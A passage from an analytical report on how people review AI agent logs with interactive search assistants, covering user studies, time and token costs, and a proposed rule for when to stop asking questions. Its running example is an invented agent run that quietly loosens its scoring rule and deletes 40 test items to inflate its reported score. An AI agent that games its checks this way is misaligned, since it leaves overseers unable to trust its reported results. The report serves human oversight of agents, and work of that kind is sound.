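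The two versions of Althea were also fairly similar. People in the summary group still used the system's tools 2.6 times per claim, compared with 5.5 times in the dialogue group. The paper describes the dialogue as giving no verdict in one place and as giving one after the evidence in another. If people in both groups eventually saw the same verdict, their equal accuracy is unsurprising. Professional fact-checkers had also already ruled on nearly all of the claims, and Althea could look up those rulings, whereas a reviewer of an agent's log has no such rulings to consult.

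The later results raise a different possibility, that people get better at checking only when they do it themselves instead of relying on an assistant. If that holds for logs, a team that always uses an assistant to search them might gradually lose the ability to tell when the assistant is wrong.

But the evidence for this is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Churina and colleagues recruited the own-search group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 46% of that group came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and those who returned may have been more capable or motivated. The researchers report that the own-search group still did better in a worst-case analysis that allowed for the dropouts.

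The own-search group also worked without Althea both times, whereas the summary and dialogue groups lost a tool they had practised with. Reviewers of agent logs would normally keep their assistant, so their unaided skill matters mainly when they have to judge its answers or work without it.

### What a direct test would need

The table compares what each study tested and how it scored the results. For Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, it covers only the final experiment.

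| Study | Interactive feature | What people had to find | Scored against known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI, by Zhao and colleagues | Several views of one log | Answers to set questions | Yes |
| AgentStepper, by Hutter and Pradel | Drill-down and a record of file changes | Answers to set questions, then an unknown bug | Yes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A checklist linked to the log | Whether an answer was right | Yes |
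| HANSEL, by Zhang and colleagues | Working copies of web pages | The correct answer, if the agent's was wrong | Yes |
| DiLLS, by Sheng and colleagues | Drill-down | Any failures in a failed run | No |
| Atlas, by Suh and colleagues | A decision tree and other views, in addition to chat | Important decisions, findings and next steps | No |
| Althea, by Churina and colleagues | Dialogue about evidence | Whether a claim was true | Yes |

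The two studies that gave people the most freedom to notice things had no answer key, and most of the others told people which answer or claim to examine. AgentStepper's bug hunt combined an open search with a known answer, but it had only 22 attempts. None of the studies of agents compared people who could ask questions with people who couldn't.

A direct test could use logs with planted errors, such as a changed scoring rule in one run and deleted records in another. Every reviewer would get the same fixed summary and time limit, but only half would have a search assistant. The researchers would ask reviewers whether they would accept the result, without hinting that anything was wrong. Some runs would need to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Reviewers would also have to say what was wrong, so that a lucky rejection didn't count as finding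 the error.

Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 170 judgments of faulty runs in each group, assuming the judgments are independent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 judgments of wrong answers for each interface, and the HANSEL study had 28.

The software should record every question as well as the final judgment, because a missed error can have several causes, each with a different remedy. If a reviewer missed the deletion at step 240, the record would show whether they never asked about missing data, asked but got "nothing found", or received the right entry but didn't see its importance.

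Finally, the experimenters could ask everyone who missed the error to find out how many of the 540 questions the agent scored. Anyone who then found the deletion within a minute or two already had an adequate search tool and had lacked only a reason to ask that question.

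## What interactive questioning costs in time, money and attention

Even a reviewer who would eventually think of the right question may run out of time first. For a review that starts from a fixed summary, the total time is roughly:

Total time = reading the summary + number of questions × (asking + waiting + reading the answer + checking it)

### The reviewer's time

Suppose the summary of the invented run takes two minutes to read and each question takes three: half a minute to type, half a minute to wait for the answer, a minute to read it and a minute to check one cited entry. A review with ten questions would then take 32 minutes. Reading the whole log would take 15 hours at an assumed speed of 250 words a minute.

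Checking the assistant's answers can easily take more time than any other part of the process. Its answer about the scoring rule cited three steps. An average step in this log has 750 words and takes three minutes to read, so reading all three would take about nine minutes.

| Way of reviewing | Time per question | Total for ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on one citation | 3 minutes | 32 minutes |
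| One minute on each of three citations | 5 minutes | 52 minutes |
| All three cited steps in full | 11 minutes | 112 minutes |

In their rating study, Manglik and colleagues asked experts to spend 5 to 10 minutes on each finding, using a coding assistant to look up claims in 250 logs. The experts had about two hours for 23 findings, or little more than five minutes each. Checking an answer about a single run should take less time than checking a finding about 250, but probably more than one minute.

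Comparing questioning with the 15 hours also exaggerates the time it saves, because hardly anyone reads a whole log. Most of Suh and colleagues' interviewees spent three hours or less reviewing a run, so a review of 32 to 112 minutes may save little time, though it could cover more of the log.

Reading part of the log can save time when a reviewer has several questions about the same few steps. Reading step 212 and the five steps on either side takes 33 minutes, the same as asking three questions and fully checking the answers. A reviewer who wants to know why the agent changed the rule, which answers the old rule had rejected and whether the agent tested the new one should probably read those 11 steps, and may also notice something they wouldn't have asked about.

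A reviewer can read a short log in full instead of asking questions about it. A person can read about 10,700 tokens in 32 minutes and about 37,000 in 112 minutes.

### The computing bill

Model providers charge by the token. An assistant can send the whole log with every question, have the provider cache the log (store the processed text so that later questions can reuse it cheaply), or search the log and send only what it finds, assumed below to be 20,000 tokens per question.

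The next table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices for the company's most capable general model, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Pricing*, an undated list that predates that release, covers the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 at the same token prices as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Those prices appear in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, which is also undated.

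| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8 | $4 | $2 |
| Output | $40 | $20 | $10 |
| Storing text in the cache | $16 (one hour) | $8 (one hour) | $5 (12 hours) |
| Rereading it from the cache | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.10 |

The storage price for Fable assumes Anthropic's standard charge of twice the input price. OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same input and output prices as Fable (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026).

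If each answer takes 2,000 output tokens, including any hidden reasoning, ten questions about the invented log cost:

| Method | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log with every question | $24.80 | $12.40 | $6.20 |
| Cached log | $6.14 | $3.34 | $1.97 |
| Search | $2.40 | $1.20 | $0.60 |

Most of the cost of the cached log is the $2.40 spent on storing it. After that, each question to Opus 5.5 costs 6 cents in input, compared with 8 cents for a search, so it would take more than 100 questions to recover the storage cost.

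Caches also expire. Anthropic's cheaper cache lasts five minutes, so a reviewer who spends 11 minutes on each question would have to store the log again every time. With Opus 5.5, storing the log ten times would cost $15 in input, compared with $12 for sending it ten times without a cache.

Search can cost more than the table shows, because the model may reread its earlier results in each round. If it searches in five rounds, each adding 4,000 tokens, and rereads all earlier results every time, the provider bills 60,000 tokens per question. Without caching, ten questions to Opus 5.5 would then cost $2.80, not much less than asking them with the log cached. Surcharges can also raise the cost. Under an earlier price list, OpenAI charged double for input in long prompts, but its later list shows no such surcharge.

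For a single log, these differences are small next to the cost of the reviewer's time. At $60 an hour, a 32-minute review costs $32. With Opus 5.5, the cached log costs $2.14 more than search, which equals about two minutes of the reviewer's time, so it is worth paying for if it saves even one question.

The choice of method matters more across many logs. Asking one question about each of 1,000 such logs would cost about $1,240 if Opus 5.5 read the logs in full and $120 if it searched them. Caching wouldn't help, because each log gets only one question. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, which would cut the $1,240 to $620.

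### What a larger analysis budget buys

A larger budget can also pay for the assistant to check its own work. In the Insights Generator, scouts propose explanations and investigators test them on every log. It cost an average of $44 and took 48 minutes per analysis of the spreadsheet and exam logs, compared with $38 and 34 minutes for Claude Code with subagents, and $5 and 15 minutes for Claude Code alone.

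Manglik and colleagues also ran the Insights Generator on the longer professional tasks, with three spending limits and then with none. A coding agent used each report to improve the agent that does the tasks, and then the cycle repeated.

| Limit per report | Valid citations | Citations per report | Quality, Opus 4.6 as judge (0–3) | Quality, GPT-5.4 as judge (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 81.6% | 112 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
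| $25 | 84.3% | 129 | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| $50 | 95.7% | 257 | 1.61 | 1.86 |
| None (about $174 spent) | 99.8% | 633 | 1.87 | 1.83 |

A citation counts as valid if the log it names exists. With a $10 limit, about 21 of the 112 citations in an average report named logs that didn't exist, compared with about one in 633 without a limit. Software can catch these citations almost for free, but the measure doesn't show whether an existing log supports the claim.

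Validity improved most when the spending limit rose from $25 to $50. At the two lower limits, the money ran out before the system sent out any investigators, so those reports contained explanations that it had not tested across the whole collection. At $50 the system sent out between one and two investigators per report on average, and without a limit it sent 12.

Returns on citation validity clearly diminish above $50, since spending about $124 more added only four percentage points. On quality, GPT-5.4 scored the unlimited report about the same as the $50 one, while Opus 4.6 scored it clearly higher. In head-to-head comparisons among the reports, both judges chose the unlimited one more often than the $50 one, though the difference was small for GPT-5.4.

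It's also unclear whether the extra money helped the agent. The unlimited version's best round solved 42 of the 144 tasks, compared with 33 or 34 for the versions with a limit, but it had seven rounds to choose from and the others had four or five. When Manglik and colleagues chose the round by its score on a separate set of tasks, as a team would have to in practice, the unlimited version solved 28, the $10 version solved 33, and the original agent averaged about 31. Each figure for the limited and unlimited versions comes from a single trial.

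Switching to a cheaper model may save more than capping the budget. A report on the professional tasks cost about $19 with GLM-5.3 Flash, compared with $174 with the more expensive model, and the judge preferred GLM-5.3 Flash's reports.

### Typing, waiting and reading

Composing questions also uses attention that the reviewer could spend on the answers. The best measurement of this comes from *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), in which 362 people searched about 4,000 live events in New York City and picked the one they found most appealing. One participant in 20 received a ticket to their chosen event or cash, so participants had some reason to choose carefully.

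One group used menus for date and event type and a simple keyword box. A second group could only chat with a language model, which drew on the same list of events. The third group had both.

| | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Satisfaction with the chosen event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Average value people put on the event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
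| Event types searched, out of 3 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Chose one of the first ten results | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |

Chat users took 30% longer than filter users and were less satisfied with both the search and the event. They also valued their event less than people who had both tools did, but the difference in value between chat and filter users could have been due to chance. The lower valuations came mainly from the 35% of participants who started with no particular event in mind, with no clear difference among those who knew what they wanted.

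Allu and Kagan randomly gave chat users one of three models, released between April 2025 and March 2026, and found that using a more capable model made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. But the models only wrote the replies, and the same software found the events in every case. A log assistant that chooses its own searches could benefit much more from a better model.

Chat users spent about 37% of their session typing and waiting, compared with 3% for filter users. Without a menu of what was available, they searched fewer types of event and asked for more things that weren't on the list, such as "food related events". Allu and Kagan suggest that the effort of prompting tired people, so they settled for something near the top of the results, but acknowledge that some may have stopped because the remaining results were no better.

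This is only an analogy for log review. Choosing an event is a matter of taste, and overlooking a slightly better concert does little harm. A log reviewer is often looking for one bad decision that may not exist, and missing it can make the whole result worthless. Log entries are also harder to interpret separately than events are, since the meaning of step 212 depends on a request some 200 steps earlier. Three menu headings can cover every event, but no equally simple menu would group the deletion at step 240 with other changes to the data. The chat tool listed events that resembled the query, while a log assistant can compare entries and explain how they relate.

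The effort of typing and waiting probably carries over to agent logs, as does the tendency to search only for what one already has in mind. The results for the group with both tools suggest keeping a log viewer's filters and timeline beside the chat. However, 51% of that group used only the menus, so the experiment is better evidence for keeping the menus than for combining the two tools.

### Costs that the budget hides

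A per-question budget leaves out the time it takes to learn a tool. If a tool takes an hour to learn and then saves 20 minutes per run, the user recovers the hour after three runs, or three years if they review one run a year. Participants in the live-events experiment used their interface only once, so practice might have narrowed the gap. Practice doesn't automatically help, though, since most of the people who used Atlas for a week never found its other views on their own.

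A reviewer who asks questions also reads the log out of order. Answers about the invented run might lead from step 290 to step 38, then to 212 and 240, and the reviewer has to work out whether each change came before or after the final score. If that takes a minute per answer, ten questions take 42 minutes instead of 32. A list of the opened steps in chronological order would help, and would also show which parts of the log the reviewer hasn't seen.

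Time records can make a bad review look efficient. Suppose a reviewer first asks whether the agent followed the instructions, and the assistant wrongly says yes. If the reviewer stops there, the review takes five minutes and appears to save 27. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who missed errors were more confident with the new interface, which suggests that a reviewer may not notice the mistake.

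Finally, a team that wants to ask questions later has to keep the raw log, while a team that relies on a fixed summary can delete the log once the summary exists. Tool results in the log may include customer records, private messages or passwords that the agent came across. Using an outside model also gives another company a copy of whatever the assistant sends. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can arrange for it to keep none.

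Search sends less of the log for each question, but ten non-overlapping searches of 20,000 tokens each could still send two-thirds of the invented log. Removing passwords and names first reduces the risk, but careless redaction can destroy evidence. For example, if software masked every number in the output at step 240, nobody could tell that 40 questions had disappeared. A team could instead set each log's deletion date based on how long someone might still need to question the result.

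### When to stop asking

In principle, another question is worth asking if:

Chance that it reveals a serious problem × cost of missing that problem > cost of the question

If a missed error would mean half an hour of rework, a question that takes five minutes is worth asking only if it has at least a 17% chance of revealing the error. If the error would waste 40 hours, a 0.2% chance is enough.

Recent answers give only a rough idea of the chance that the next question will turn up something. Even if questions were random draws, ten in a row that turned up nothing would be consistent with a chance as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Lowering that limit to 0.2% would take more than 1,400 such answers in a row. For routine work, a reviewer can reasonably stop after a few answers that turn up nothing, but when the stakes are high, the reviewer also needs to know which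 parts of the log someone has read.

The following rule is an untested proposal, and its thresholds are matters of judgment. The reviewer always starts with the standing questions about missing items, changes to the test for success, and deletions.

| Cost of a missed error | When to stop |
|---|---|
| An hour or less of rework | Two questions in a row turn up nothing |
| A day or more of wasted work | Four in a row turn up nothing, and the reviewer has read every cited step |
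| Serious harm, or a decision that is hard to reverse | The same, and a person has also read every command that changed or deleted something |

A question turns up something if its answer could change whether the reviewer accepts the result, or if it raises a new question. The count of questions that found nothing then goes back to zero. An answer of "nothing found" adds to the count only if the question covered a new subject and the assistant listed what it searched. Without these conditions, a reviewer could reach the limit by rewording one failed search.

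In the invented run, all three standing questions turn up something. If the next two don't, a reviewer with little at stake stops after those five questions, which take 27 minutes. When the stakes are highest, the reviewer asks four more questions after the standing ones and reads every cited step, which takes 79 minutes. If 30 steps contain commands that change or delete files, reading those steps in full can add 90 minutes, bringing the total to just under three hours.

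A discovery can also end the review early. The answer to the first standing question shows that only 500 of the 540 questions were counted in the final score. A reviewer who only has to decide whether to accept the 84% can reject it at that point, after seven minutes, but one who wants to correct the figure has to continue, because restoring the 40 questions would not undo the relaxed scoring rule.

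If time runs out before the rule allows the reviewer to stop, they should record which questions they didn't ask and which commands nobody read, so that whoever uses the result knows the review was incomplete.
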